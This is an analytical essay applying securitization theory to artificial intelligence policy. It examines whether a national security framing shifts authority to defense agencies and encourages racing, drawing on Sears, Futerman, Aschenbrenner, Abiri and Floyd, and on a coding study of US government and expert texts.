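# The securitization of AI and the shift of authority to national security agencies

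## What securitization means

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. (The word's meaning in finance, bundling loans into tradable securities, is unrelated.) The Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars, developed the idea in the late 1980s. Researchers have since applied it to migration, disease, climate change, energy supplies and, more recently, artificial intelligence. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) reports that US officials increasingly present AI as a matter of national security, and that this framing has drawn the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency into overseeing it. The theory attracts interest largely because it predicts that once people accept AI as a security issue, different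 people will make the decisions, less openly and more hurriedly.

### The Copenhagen account

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitization theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They started from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of speech acts, which are sentences that do something as well as describe something. Austin's examples, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) repeats, were saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship. Wæver had already argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that "security" works the same way. A state representative who says the word moves a problem into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means will block it.

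Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, meaning a person or body with enough standing to be heard, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, most often a state. The actor also proposes extraordinary measures against the threat, such as secrecy or unchecked executive power, that ordinary political rules would not allow. Together, the declaration and the proposal are a securitizing move. The move becomes securitization if it is accepted by its audience, the people whose consent the actor needs, such as legislators, officials or the public. If the audience refuses, the issue stays in normal politics, where people bargain in the open and weigh it against other priorities.

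Wæver argues that a threat to a state's survival must come before every other issue, because a state that loses its sovereignty can no longer deal with the rest. Claiming such a threat is therefore useful to power holders, who can try to securitize an issue simply to gain control of it. Wæver did not think there was any easy way to prevent this.

Gideon Futerman gives an example in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay against treating advanced AI as a national security contest. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the air pollution kills ten of B's citizens a year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. But if A fires a missile that kills five people in B, bombing the launch site becomes a realistic option. The missile kills fewer people but provokes a stronger response, so the death toll alone can't determine what counts as a security issue.

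Futerman grants that material facts affect how easily an issue becomes a security matter, but he holds that the way people construct it is decisive. His power plant example does not fully support this. Firing a missile is a deliberate act and a sign that more may follow, whereas next year's pollution will probably kill about as many people as this year's. A government that bombs the launcher could be making a sensible guess about the future. Wæver himself observes that environmental threats are generally unintentional, while security as a field grew up around contests between opposing wills. Futerman's comparison of two kinds of terrorism supports his claim better, because both are deliberate. White nationalist terrorism in the United States never provoked the surveillance and policing that Islamic terrorism did, although no white nationalist attack came near the death toll of September 11.

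The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that an argument gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and they never specify how much is enough. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, collects several scholars' complaints about this. One proposed remedy is to treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so a researcher still has to decide how much change counts. An argument also usually has more than one audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the British public but won the formal agreement of Parliament, which was what he needed. The review's term for a body in Parliament's position is the "enabling audience". In the case of AI, an opinion poll and a vote in Congress would therefore measure different kinds of acceptance,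 and a government may need only one of them.

Wæver's 1995 definition was blunter: "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so." Under that definition, no attempt could fail because an audience rejected it. The 1998 version, in which the audience can refuse, is more useful for studying AI because it allows for failed attempts, which are informative but easy to miss. According to the review, studies of securitization have concentrated on successful cases, which probably makes it look easier than it is.

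Securitization theory does not settle whether a danger is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that demands emergency powers to repel an invading army is also making a securitizing move, even though the threat is real. Wæver later described "securityness" as a quality "not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). Evidence that officials have securitized AI would therefore not show that they have exaggerated the danger. Even if the danger is real, secrecy or emergency powers may be the wrong response.

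### The Paris amendment

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and other scholars in what is known as the Paris School thought the Copenhagen account paid too much attention to speeches. In their view, agencies can also turn an issue into a security issue through routine work, such as collecting data, writing procedures, hiring specialists and buying equipment, without anyone declaring an emergency.

Bigo's main example is "insecurity professionals", such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. They came to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one continuous problem. This displaced other views of migration, such as seeing it as a result of global inequality. The professionals' influence rests partly on their claim to know more than outsiders about what is at stake, and the academics and other experts who join them give that claim scientific legitimacy.

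Two further cases in the review show that securitization can be undramatic. Thierry Balzacq studied the databases that European Union bodies use to exchange security information. Linking the databases extended the reach of the security field and turned some of the staff who used them into security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones that governments set up inside airports. Ordinary laws created these zones, even though they look like an exception to normal legal protection. If that is right, observers who look only for openly declared exceptions will miss much of the securitization that takes place.

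Researchers following the two accounts look at different evidence and can reach different conclusions. Those following the Copenhagen account read speeches, strategies and votes to find the moment when an audience agreed to set aside the usual rules. Those following the Paris account read budgets, staff lists, contracts, testing procedures and classification guides. If a president calls AI a matter of national survival and nothing else happens, the Copenhagen researcher records a failed attempt at securitization, while the Paris researcher has almost nothing to record. If an intelligence agency quietly acquires the job of testing AI models through an ordinary appropriation, without any speech, only the Paris researcher will notice.

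Speeches are easy to make, so a researcher who counts them will tend to see securitization where there is only rhetoric. Security agencies also do a great many routine things, and if every new office or database counts as securitization, the concept stops distinguishing anything. It makes sense to study both speeches and routine, and many researchers do. The review warns against taking the "schools" too literally, since few scholars fit neatly into one of them.

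### Threats, risks and normal politics

The Copenhagen account treats an issue on the political agenda mainly as either normal politics or an emergency. Much of what governments say about AI fits neither category, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a three-way distinction that they adapt from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose a new AI model is very good at finding flaws in software. One official warns that a hostile state will use such models to shut down the power grid, and that the country must act now. This is threat-based securitization, which names an adversary or a direct danger, calls for urgent defense, and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Her colleague points out that hospitals and utilities run old software that nobody has repaired, and he asks for testing before release,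 safety margins and continuing checks. This is risk-based securitization, which describes conditions that could lead to harm, without naming an enemy, and calls for precaution and steady management. A legislator asks what the testing would cost small firms and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. This is normal politics, also called politicization, in which people trade one good against another.

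The official who asks for testing has not securitized anything under the strict 1998 definition, since he claims no threat to survival and wants no exceptional powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still count such cases as securitization because the speakers set AI apart from conventional policy and tie it to a protected object such as national security. Keeping these cases separate from threat-based securitization matters more than the label, because most of the theory's worrying predictions concern the threat-based kind. A government could talk at length about AI's security risks in the risk-based sense without moving any decisions to the military.

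### National and larger frames, and the way back

The referent object, meaning who or what needs protecting, is a separate choice. In national securitization it is the state. In 1995 Wæver thought this was the only version that made sense, and he dismissed "global security" as an unclear term. By 2009 he and Buzan were writing about macrosecuritization, in which a larger-scale threat organizes many smaller securitizations. Its referent object is bigger than any one state and might be the West, socialism or Islam. In the debate over AI it is usually humanity.

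A government can view AI as a danger to humanity and to the nation at the same time, but the two views tend to call for different policies. People who warn of a danger to humanity normally mean that the technology itself is the threat, and they ask for restraint by everyone. Those who warn of a danger to the nation often mean that a rival will get AI first, which is a reason to build it sooner. "AI is a security threat" can mean either, so listeners learn very little from it until the speaker adds whose security is at stake and what threatens it.

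An issue can also move out of the sphere of security, which is how *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) defines desecuritization. Wæver took his main example from the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated almost any contact with Western society as a threat to the state, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it. Western supporters of détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, tried to take that pretext away, an aim Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics!" West Germany's policy toward the East rested on stabilizing the existing order so that people could later change it, on the reasoning that a regime that felt less threatened would have less excuse to treat every exchange of people or ideas as an attack.

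He credits détente with softening those societies, though he doesn't claim that it brought the regimes down. On his reading, a securitizing move stopped working in 1989. In earlier crises, a new leader had called for the restoration of order and the elite had supported him. This time the elite had lost confidence in its own account of the world, and nobody wanted to make that call. The audience that mattered was inside the regime, which is relevant to cases where the securitizing actor is a government and most of the argument takes place between its own departments.

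### Four claims about AI

Critics who apply this theory to AI tend to treat four claims as one: that AI has become a national security issue, that defense and intelligence agencies therefore take over the decisions, that public deliberation shrinks, and that the result is racing. Racing means speeding up development, and compromising safety, for fear that a rival will get there first. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence.

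| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The security frame has taken hold | Speakers across parties and agencies describe AI as bearing on the survival of the state, and an enabling audience backs exceptional steps in response | Threat language stays with a few speakers, or legislators hear it and go on treating AI as a matter of jobs, prices and privacy |
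| The frame moves authority | Defense or intelligence bodies gain vetoes, money or staff for decisions that civilian bodies used to make | Security bodies advise while civilians decide, or civilian bodies gain as much |
| The frame narrows deliberation | Officials classify the grounds for decisions, close hearings, or rule out options on security grounds without arguing the case | Officials publish the rules and opponents can contest them, or security concerns bring public hearings to matters that companies had settled in private |
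| The frame favors racing | Decision-makers cite a rival as their reason for shortening or skipping safety work | Companies cut the same corners for commercial reasons, or officials who accept the frame slow development down or negotiate with the rival |

The comparisons in the table are hard to make. The claim about authority requires an earlier arrangement to compare against, and much of AI had none because no civilian agency ever had the power to approve or block a new model. An intelligence agency that takes up this power gains authority without anyone losing it, except perhaps the companies. Deliberation is hard to compare for a similar reason. If a few executives previously decided in private, a classified government process may be no less open than what it replaced.

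The order of events gives some evidence of cause and effect. If the speeches came before the budgets, that fits the Copenhagen account. If an agency already had the staff and tools before the speeches, the security framing may be a justification for a shift that had already happened. Huysmans notes that technical systems often precede the political framing and shape it. A third possibility is that AI systems became more dangerous and officials changed their language and institutions in response. To distinguish this from an effect of the framing, a researcher would want to compare cases with similar AI capabilities but different framing, such as two governments facing the same models, or one government before and after a change of leadership. Such cases are few, and in all of them other factors differ too.

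## The arguments for and against a security frame

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, supplied the theory behind much of the case against a national security frame for AI. In his 2023 dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to all of humanity. He defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy on an issue" presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

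No world authority can act for humanity, so in Sears's account the great powers decide whether such a warning succeeds. (In a separate paper he defined a great power as a state able to endanger humanity, and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified among eight leading states.) Within each great power, a narrative about protecting humanity competes with one about protecting the nation. Sears thought the outcome depended on the stability of the distribution of power among states, the influence and aims of domestic securitizing actors, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. When these conditions favor the national narrative, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

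Sears compared three cases in detail: the attempt at international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onward. He also studied others more briefly, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. The comparison is sensible because the United States and the Soviet Union were the central powers in both completed cases, yet they agreed to ban biological weapons and failed to agree on atomic ones, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference. But three variables are a lot to test on three detailed cases, one of them unfinished. A researcher who knows how a case ended can usually find a leader's belief or a shift in power that fits the outcome.

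Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure is also a problem, because it counts the inadequate response as part of the failure. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman argues that if national narratives lead to macrosecuritization failure, they are "definitionally" dangerous. A reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had put it badly and said he could imagine macrosecuritization failing while states still acted effectively. Supporting Sears's theory requires evidence that the national narrative came first and weakened the response, which only the detailed histories can provide.

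Sears thought the national narrative on AI was ahead. Experts were warning of a danger to humanity, but the great powers treated the technology largely as a means to supremacy. He died in March 2023, before the Biden administration issued its executive order on AI and before leaders of AI companies publicly compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, so his account covers only the early period. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, a colleague recalls that he was planning a paper on AI and "the Tragedy of Great Power Politics".

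Later work offers other reasons why shared dangers go unaddressed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a study of the atomic bomb that builds on Sears, emphasizes disagreement about the danger itself. According to the summary in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people at the time disputed whether the bomb was an existential threat, and the same may hold for AI. In that case, the leaders who built the bomb may not have believed that humanity was at stake, so they need not have ranked the nation above it. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, attributes the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm partly to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Better evidence of a shared danger might do little to change that sense.

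### From frame to race

Set out as premises, the critics' argument about AI runs like this:

1. Officials present AI as a matter of the state's survival, with a rival state as the threat.
2. Survival comes before other goods, so decisions pass to the agencies that deal with enemies.
3. Those agencies work in secret and judge each option by whether it helps against the rival, so other options drop out of the discussion.
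4. Falling behind now looks more dangerous than the technology itself, so leaders accept weaker safety in exchange for speed.
5. The rival notices, draws the same conclusion and speeds up, which seems to confirm what the officials believed at the start.

Futerman criticizes *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, which will speed up progress and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." Futerman reads this as a securitizing move that presents China as the threat. He also thinks the essay could help cause the race it predicts, because officials who hear from experts that a race is inevitable will prepare for one.

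The comments under *Against Aschenbrenner* showed a weakness in this criticism. One commenter agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but disliked how he argued, particularly his claims that only a small circle understood the situation and that the outcome was inevitable. Another answered that these were empirical claims, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why. The first commenter replied that a person can say true things in a way that shuts down questions. That is fair, but it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner is mistaken. If China really is about to steal the most capable models, an essay that alarms officials is useful to them. A few commenters did address specific claims. One doubted that tiny drones could undermine nuclear deterrence, because they can't carry enough battery, but found it plausible that AI would affect deterrence in other ways.

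The second premise is shakier than it looks. Wæver's reasoning explains why a matter of survival would take priority, but not which officials would then handle it. During the Covid pandemic, governments took the extraordinary measure of confining people to their homes, and health officials were at the center of the response. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Rita Floyd, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham who works on the ethics of securitization, cites Covid as proof that full securitization can happen without terrorism or another intended threat. She calls securitization "rhetorical" if an audience merely accepts the claim of a threat, and "full" if behavior also changes. Authority probably does move toward soldiers and intelligence officers when the threat is an enemy, because dealing with enemies is their job. If the threat is a flaw in the technology, an engineering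 regulator has at least as good a claim to authority.

Futerman's argument against closed debate relies partly on the example of the atomic scientists who lost influence once the security establishment took over their subject. He adds that the public seems to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously than governments do, so making the decisions in private would remove a source of caution.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that they use an arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify looser standards, especially for military AI. Khlaaf and West take their own standard from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical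 experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living.

Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so having a rival evidently doesn't have to lower standards. It is also hard to show that a threshold for AI has fallen when, as Khlaaf and West acknowledge, nobody has yet agreed on one. Their case is stronger for military systems, because the US Department of Defense already has a standard that defines acceptable risk, MIL-STD-882, and an exemption for AI would be visible. If they are right about the talk of extinction, a frame that puts humanity first can shut the public out too.

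*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the fourth premise, that leaders will trade safety for speed. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. One of his examples is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which passed the US House of Representatives in 2025 but never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China.

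Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules greatly slow developers, and if the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He disputes all three conditions. The measured performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Deregulation makes it easier for adversaries to spread disinformation and for small groups to develop biological weapons, and it encourages companies to deploy systems that nobody can control.

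Abiri's evidence is uneven. Two countries with equally good models could still differ widely in what they do with them, for instance if one has far more computing power. Much of the research on the effects of regulation concerns environmental rules, and a review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is decent evidence that regulation does little harm to competitiveness, but weaker evidence that it helps. Fast copying can also be an argument against slowing down, since a country that did so alone would lose its lead within months.

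Abiri shows at most that racing is a bad strategy. The critics also need to show that leaders who adopt a security frame will race anyway. He says they race largely out of self-interest, because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. If so, the security frame may be a convenient excuse for something companies already wanted, and dropping it would leave the commercial pressure in place. Abiri also does not reject the frame himself, since he agrees that AI raises national security problems and concludes that they call for stronger regulation.

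The final premise describes a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. In their book on AI, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie predicted a security dilemma of an "existential nature" because they expected states to rush to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* points out that the same book warns that unmanaged AI would endanger its creators. A government that took this warning seriously would have less reason to want to be first.

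### Aschenbrenner's case for state control

Aschenbrenner's first argument for putting the state in charge is the risk of theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. He worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an AI that can do AI research, just before progress accelerates sharply. He doesn't think private companies can hold off a determined foreign intelligence service without the vetting, secure facilities and counterintelligence that a government can provide. If superintelligence could win wars even against a nuclear-armed opponent, he also thinks it would be reckless to leave startup executives in command of it, when a government at least has a chain of command and some legal checks. So he expects a government-led effort, which he calls "the Project", and he wants it to succeed.

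Aschenbrenner also makes an argument about safety, which one reader complained that Futerman had left out. He thinks that researchers can solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, if they have some time at the critical moment. In his view, the United States could spend an extra six months on alignment if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months, so moving quickly now would allow more caution later.

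Futerman doubts that officials would slow down once they were ahead, because to build the lead they first have to convince themselves that survival depends on AI supremacy. He points to the "missile gap" of the Cold War and to the Manhattan Project, which carried on after the German bomb program had failed. These examples show that a security establishment can keep racing without a competitor, though not that it always will. A project whose leaders had planned a pause from the start might behave differently. But Aschenbrenner's plan still depends on officials slowing down when speed seems most valuable to them.

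The worry about theft is well founded, but it does not support all of Aschenbrenner's conclusions. A government can require background checks and secure buildings, as it does of defense contractors, without taking over a company's research. Futerman himself accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights could be useful, but he thinks ordinary politics can deliver them.

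Futerman also objects that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words ("they are clearly not the way") and then argues in a circle: the United States can't pause because it is in a security contest, and it has to accept the contest because it can't pause. Aschenbrenner himself estimates that the last stages of development might cost so much that only a government could pay for them. A government could then come close to a pause by declining to pay, as long as private investors didn't provide the money.

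Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner underrates the risk of war. If Chinese leaders understand that superintelligence could defeat their nuclear deterrent, they have a reason to strike before the United States finishes building it. If they don't, the United States has much less reason to race. But they could also take AI seriously enough to compete and still be too unsure of its effects to start a war over it. Futerman thinks the same uncertainty could make an agreement possible. Nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side can count on winning, so both might prefer a deal to a gamble. Negotiators trying to control atomic energy in 1946 had a harder task because one side already had the bomb.

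Some readers sided with Aschenbrenner mainly because they saw no realistic alternative. One thought political opposition to any sensible measure was so strong that only national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to overcome it. Futerman replied that doubts about a humanity frame are no reason to endorse a national frame with such a poor record.

### National measures that protect everyone

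Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells question the assumption that protecting the nation conflicts with protecting humanity. They describe a "positive linkage" between the two when states see the same threat, so that what one state does for its own security also protects the others. For example, a government might fear that terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon. To protect its citizens, it could make AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. These measures would also make people in other countries safer.

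A security measure aimed at a rival can also make everyone safer. For example, the US government might force AI companies to guard their model weights so that China can't copy them, which could also keep the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with the US decision to end its own biological weapons program, which was meant to keep the technology from adversaries but reduced the risk of biological attack for everyone.

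Futerman, drawing on Sears, counts biological weapons among the cases where the humanity narrative at least partly succeeded. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say states first dismantled their programs out of national interest and only later negotiated the convention. If they have the order right, the national frame prepared the way for the shared one. They think this could happen again with AI, because mobilizing an existing state apparatus is easier than starting with a multilateral effort.

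Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't claim that a security frame always works. A state that sees AI chiefly as a way to beat a rival will probably militarize it, spend more and act with less caution. Other states might consider attacking its data centers before it gains a lead they could never close. They conclude that the choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, matters less than how officials describe the threat and what they do about it. This considerably weakens the critics' argument, because a security frame leads to racing only if the threat is a rival. A government that fears AI-assisted terrorism, or losing control of its own systems, can believe that the nation's survival is at stake and have no reason to hurry.

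A humanity frame has its own dangers. Sears had proposed a policy of "existential security" with humankind as its referent object. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) replied that somebody would have to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures it justifies. They warn that the people deciding could be a global security elite that presents its own interests as everyone's. They also worry that treating risks as security matters could make security measures spread widely, because so many things could lead to some future harm. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which leads him to consider surveillance of the whole planet as a defense against destructive technologies. This is a reason to be cautious about risk-based securitization too, even though it sounds milder than the threat-based kind.

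### Floyd's test for just securitization

One can ask whether a particular act of securitization would be right, rather than choose between the frames in general. Floyd has developed criteria for this by adapting just war theory.

She begins with a just reason, which must be an objective existential threat, not just one that officials believe in. A foreign service trying to steal weights is a present threat, though perhaps not an existential one. Superintelligence might be an existential threat, but it doesn't exist yet. Aschenbrenner's case depends on the forecast that theft now will lead to catastrophe later, which is the part that people dispute.

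The referent object also has to deserve protection. According to Floyd's *Symposium introduction*, human beings deserve it in their own right, and anything else deserves it only because of what it contributes to human needs. A state that keeps its people safe could meet this test. Anyone who invokes "American leadership in AI" would have to explain which human needs would go unmet if another country led, because leadership does not deserve protection for its own sake.

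*Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd, 2019) requires right intention, meaning that securitizing actors must sincerely aim to protect what they say they are protecting. It is difficult to judge the sincerity of companies that warn about China while asking for lighter regulation. The same is true of Aschenbrenner, since Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention his investment firm as a possible influence on his views. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't prove insincerity.

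Floyd's proportionality criterion requires the expected good of securitization to exceed the expected harm, and it counts only the good named in the just cause. A government that securitizes AI to prevent theft therefore can't include economic growth or prestige among the benefits, but it must count the harm if its measures push another country into racing.

Under Floyd's criterion, securitization must also have a better chance of success than less harmful options, and whether it does depends on the measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that a rule requiring developers of large models to report on their training and testing is ordinary politics, much like the rules for drugs and aircraft. A government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably have to securitize AI first. The criterion would therefore rule out emergency powers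 for the reporting rule, but might allow them for the system of control if ordinary legislation was unlikely to provide the same protection.

Further criteria apply once securitization is under way. *Just Conduct in Securitization* (Floyd, 2019) rules out measures that exceed the threat or target a different issue. The danger of theft could justify secrecy about where a company stores its model weights and how it guards them, but it would be a poor reason to withhold safety test results from legislators unless those results would help a thief.

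Securitization that passes all these tests is still only permissible. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only after less harmful measures have been tried and have failed. She allows an exception when there is already strong enough evidence that those measures would fail, as when ballistic missiles are incoming and there is no time for diplomacy. Aschenbrenner in effect claims that exception for AI. Futerman thinks there is more time than that. The plan for international control of atomic energy failed, but it took only about a year to draft and negotiate, and a temporary slowdown in AI would give negotiators longer. Floyd cautions that a last-resort test is useful only to the extent that people agree on what counts as a viable alternative, and the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether a pause is viable at all.

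*The morality of security*, a symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues, includes a response by the criminologist Ian Loader subtitled "On the limits of limiting security practices". Secrecy is one such limit, because if a government classifies its reasons, outsiders can't judge how sincere it is, how much harm it expects or which alternatives it considered.

### Cause or report

Officials who speak of an AI contest with China may be creating a rivalry or reporting one, and argument alone can't settle which. Futerman thinks they are largely creating it, because once leaders believe that survival depends on AI supremacy, a race begins even if no real competitor exists. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI has military value, and Chinese leaders can recognize it, no matter how Americans talk.

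Sears's theory doesn't settle whether the security frame causes the race, because one of his variables is the distribution of power itself. A shifting balance between the United States and China could lead officials both to adopt a national narrative and to hurry. The frame and the race would then appear together even if neither caused the other, and different language would change very little. A fair test needs a case in which the framing changed while the rivalry stayed much the same. The ban on biological weapons, in the middle of the Cold War, is a candidate. The failure to control atomic energy is harder to interpret, because relations between Washington and Moscow were getting worse during the debate.

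Futerman and Aschenbrenner could also both be partly right. An American official who reads that China is racing may fund a larger program in response, which gives Chinese officials who learn of it good evidence that the Americans are racing. Once China races in response, the original claim is true, but that doesn't show whether it was true when someone first made it.

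## What official and expert texts say

Several researchers have tried to find out who uses security language about AI, and how often, by coding or counting the words in strategies, executive orders, commission reports and public statements. Their results bear on the claim that the security frame has become established, and they are useful background for asking whether such language makes governments race.

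### Coding American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most direct attempt to examine official and expert texts on AI and security. They collected 25 texts from US government bodies, from scientific organizations and independent experts, and from the press, mainly CNN and *The New York Times*. For the government texts, they searched departmental websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They also kept texts that didn't fit their expectations.

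Coding a text means labeling each passage by what it is about. A sentence about a rival army buying AI-guided drones might get the codes "adversary" and "militarization", and a sentence in favor of safety tests might get "risk" and "regulation". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took their first codes from securitization theory, added more after a first round of reading, and ended up with thirty. They used the program Atlas.ti to count how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

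The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Of the 255 "adversary" codings, 18 (about 7 percent) coincided with "militarization" and only one with "regulation". "Risk" coincided more often with "regulation" (about 6 percent of its codings) than with "militarization" (about 2 percent), and "catastrophic" never coincided with "militarization". These overlaps support the distinction between threat-based and risk-based securitization, although the researchers who chose the codes also applied them, and they report no check on whether a second coder would have agreed.

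Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells contrast the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order, where "risk" accounted for another 42.24 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report.

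The paper's main explanation is that a national security commission writes about enemies and armies because that is its job. The most military text it describes, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, fits this explanation poorly. "Militarization" made up 43.7 percent of that report's codings, four times the commission's share, but the service is a nonpartisan research office for legislators and has no defense mission. The report was about AI and national security, so it naturally discussed weapons. A document's subject may matter as much as the institution that wrote it.

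Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the language follows the administration in office. Most of their threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, and the risk-based ones are more common under Biden. But Trump's administration produced both kinds. His 2019 order on AI included a plan for protecting the American advantage in the technology, while his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government mostly treated security as a matter of indirect consequences.

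Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this evidence inconclusive, which seems right. The commission's report and Biden's order differ in author, administration and date, and ChatGPT was released between them. A better comparison would set a defense document from the Biden years beside a civilian document from Trump's. Trump's return to office in January 2025 offers another test. If the administration drives the language, civilian agencies should have started to write more about adversaries. No one appears to have published a comparable coding of US texts from 2025 and 2026, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells submitted their article in November 2024, too early to cover them.

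Only two of the 25 texts counted as normal politics. One was a September 2024 State Department text on Secretary of State Antony Blinken's remarks about AI and sustainable development, which mentioned no threat, no enemy and nothing in need of protection. The researchers looked for government documents that discussed security, risks or threats, so a Labor Department paper on AI and wages would probably not have qualified. The study can therefore show how security talk varies, but not how much of all American AI policy it makes up, even though it accounted for 92 percent of these texts.

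### Scientists who speak for humanity

Most of the scientific texts in the study present humanity as what needs protection. The main examples are three statements issued in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. They refer to "humanity" and to "states" in the plural, and their repeated use of "catastrophic" conveys more urgency than Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in the government documents. However, both Chinese and Western scientists take part in these meetings, so a joint statement would be unlikely to present China as the enemy.

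Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the three statements as risk-based because they call for research and international governance, not extraordinary measures. They class the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. The second classification is debatable, since the statement is a single sentence that names no enemy and says only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority". It proposes no extraordinary measures, so on the strict definition it isn't a securitizing move.

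Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also stretch the humanity frame to cover some of its opponents. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* urged readers not to call AI an existential threat, yet they count articles like this one as treating humanity as the threatened object. In the sentence they quote, the article asks policymakers for rules that address real risks instead of fictional ones. That could easily be read as normal politics, so researchers looking for securitization may find it in texts that reject it.

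Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class two expert texts in their study as national and threat-based, rather than putting humanity first. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* aims to protect the "free world" and presents the United States as its representative, threatened by China. Project 2025, a policy agenda from a large group of conservative think tanks, demands an end to American help for the Chinese Communist Party's approach to AI. Scientists mostly invoke humanity and security bodies mostly invoke adversaries in the texts the study describes, but this pattern comes from a handful of documents and has clear exceptions.

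### What a word count can miss

A much simpler method is to count words. For example, *Situational Awareness* uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, according to an unconfirmed count attributed to Futerman. Even if these figures are slightly off, a ratio of about five to one suggests that Aschenbrenner cares more about the nation than about humankind, which fits both Futerman's reading and the classification by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells.

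The ratio could still mislead. "National security" is often part of an institutional label, such as "national security officials", and a writer can mention those officials without claiming that the nation's survival is at stake. A writer can also refer to humanity as "the world", "mankind" or "all of us", which a search for "humanity" would not find. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify the "free world" as what Aschenbrenner seeks to protect, but that phrase contains neither search term. The essay is also about 165 pages long, so 31 mentions come to roughly one every five pages.

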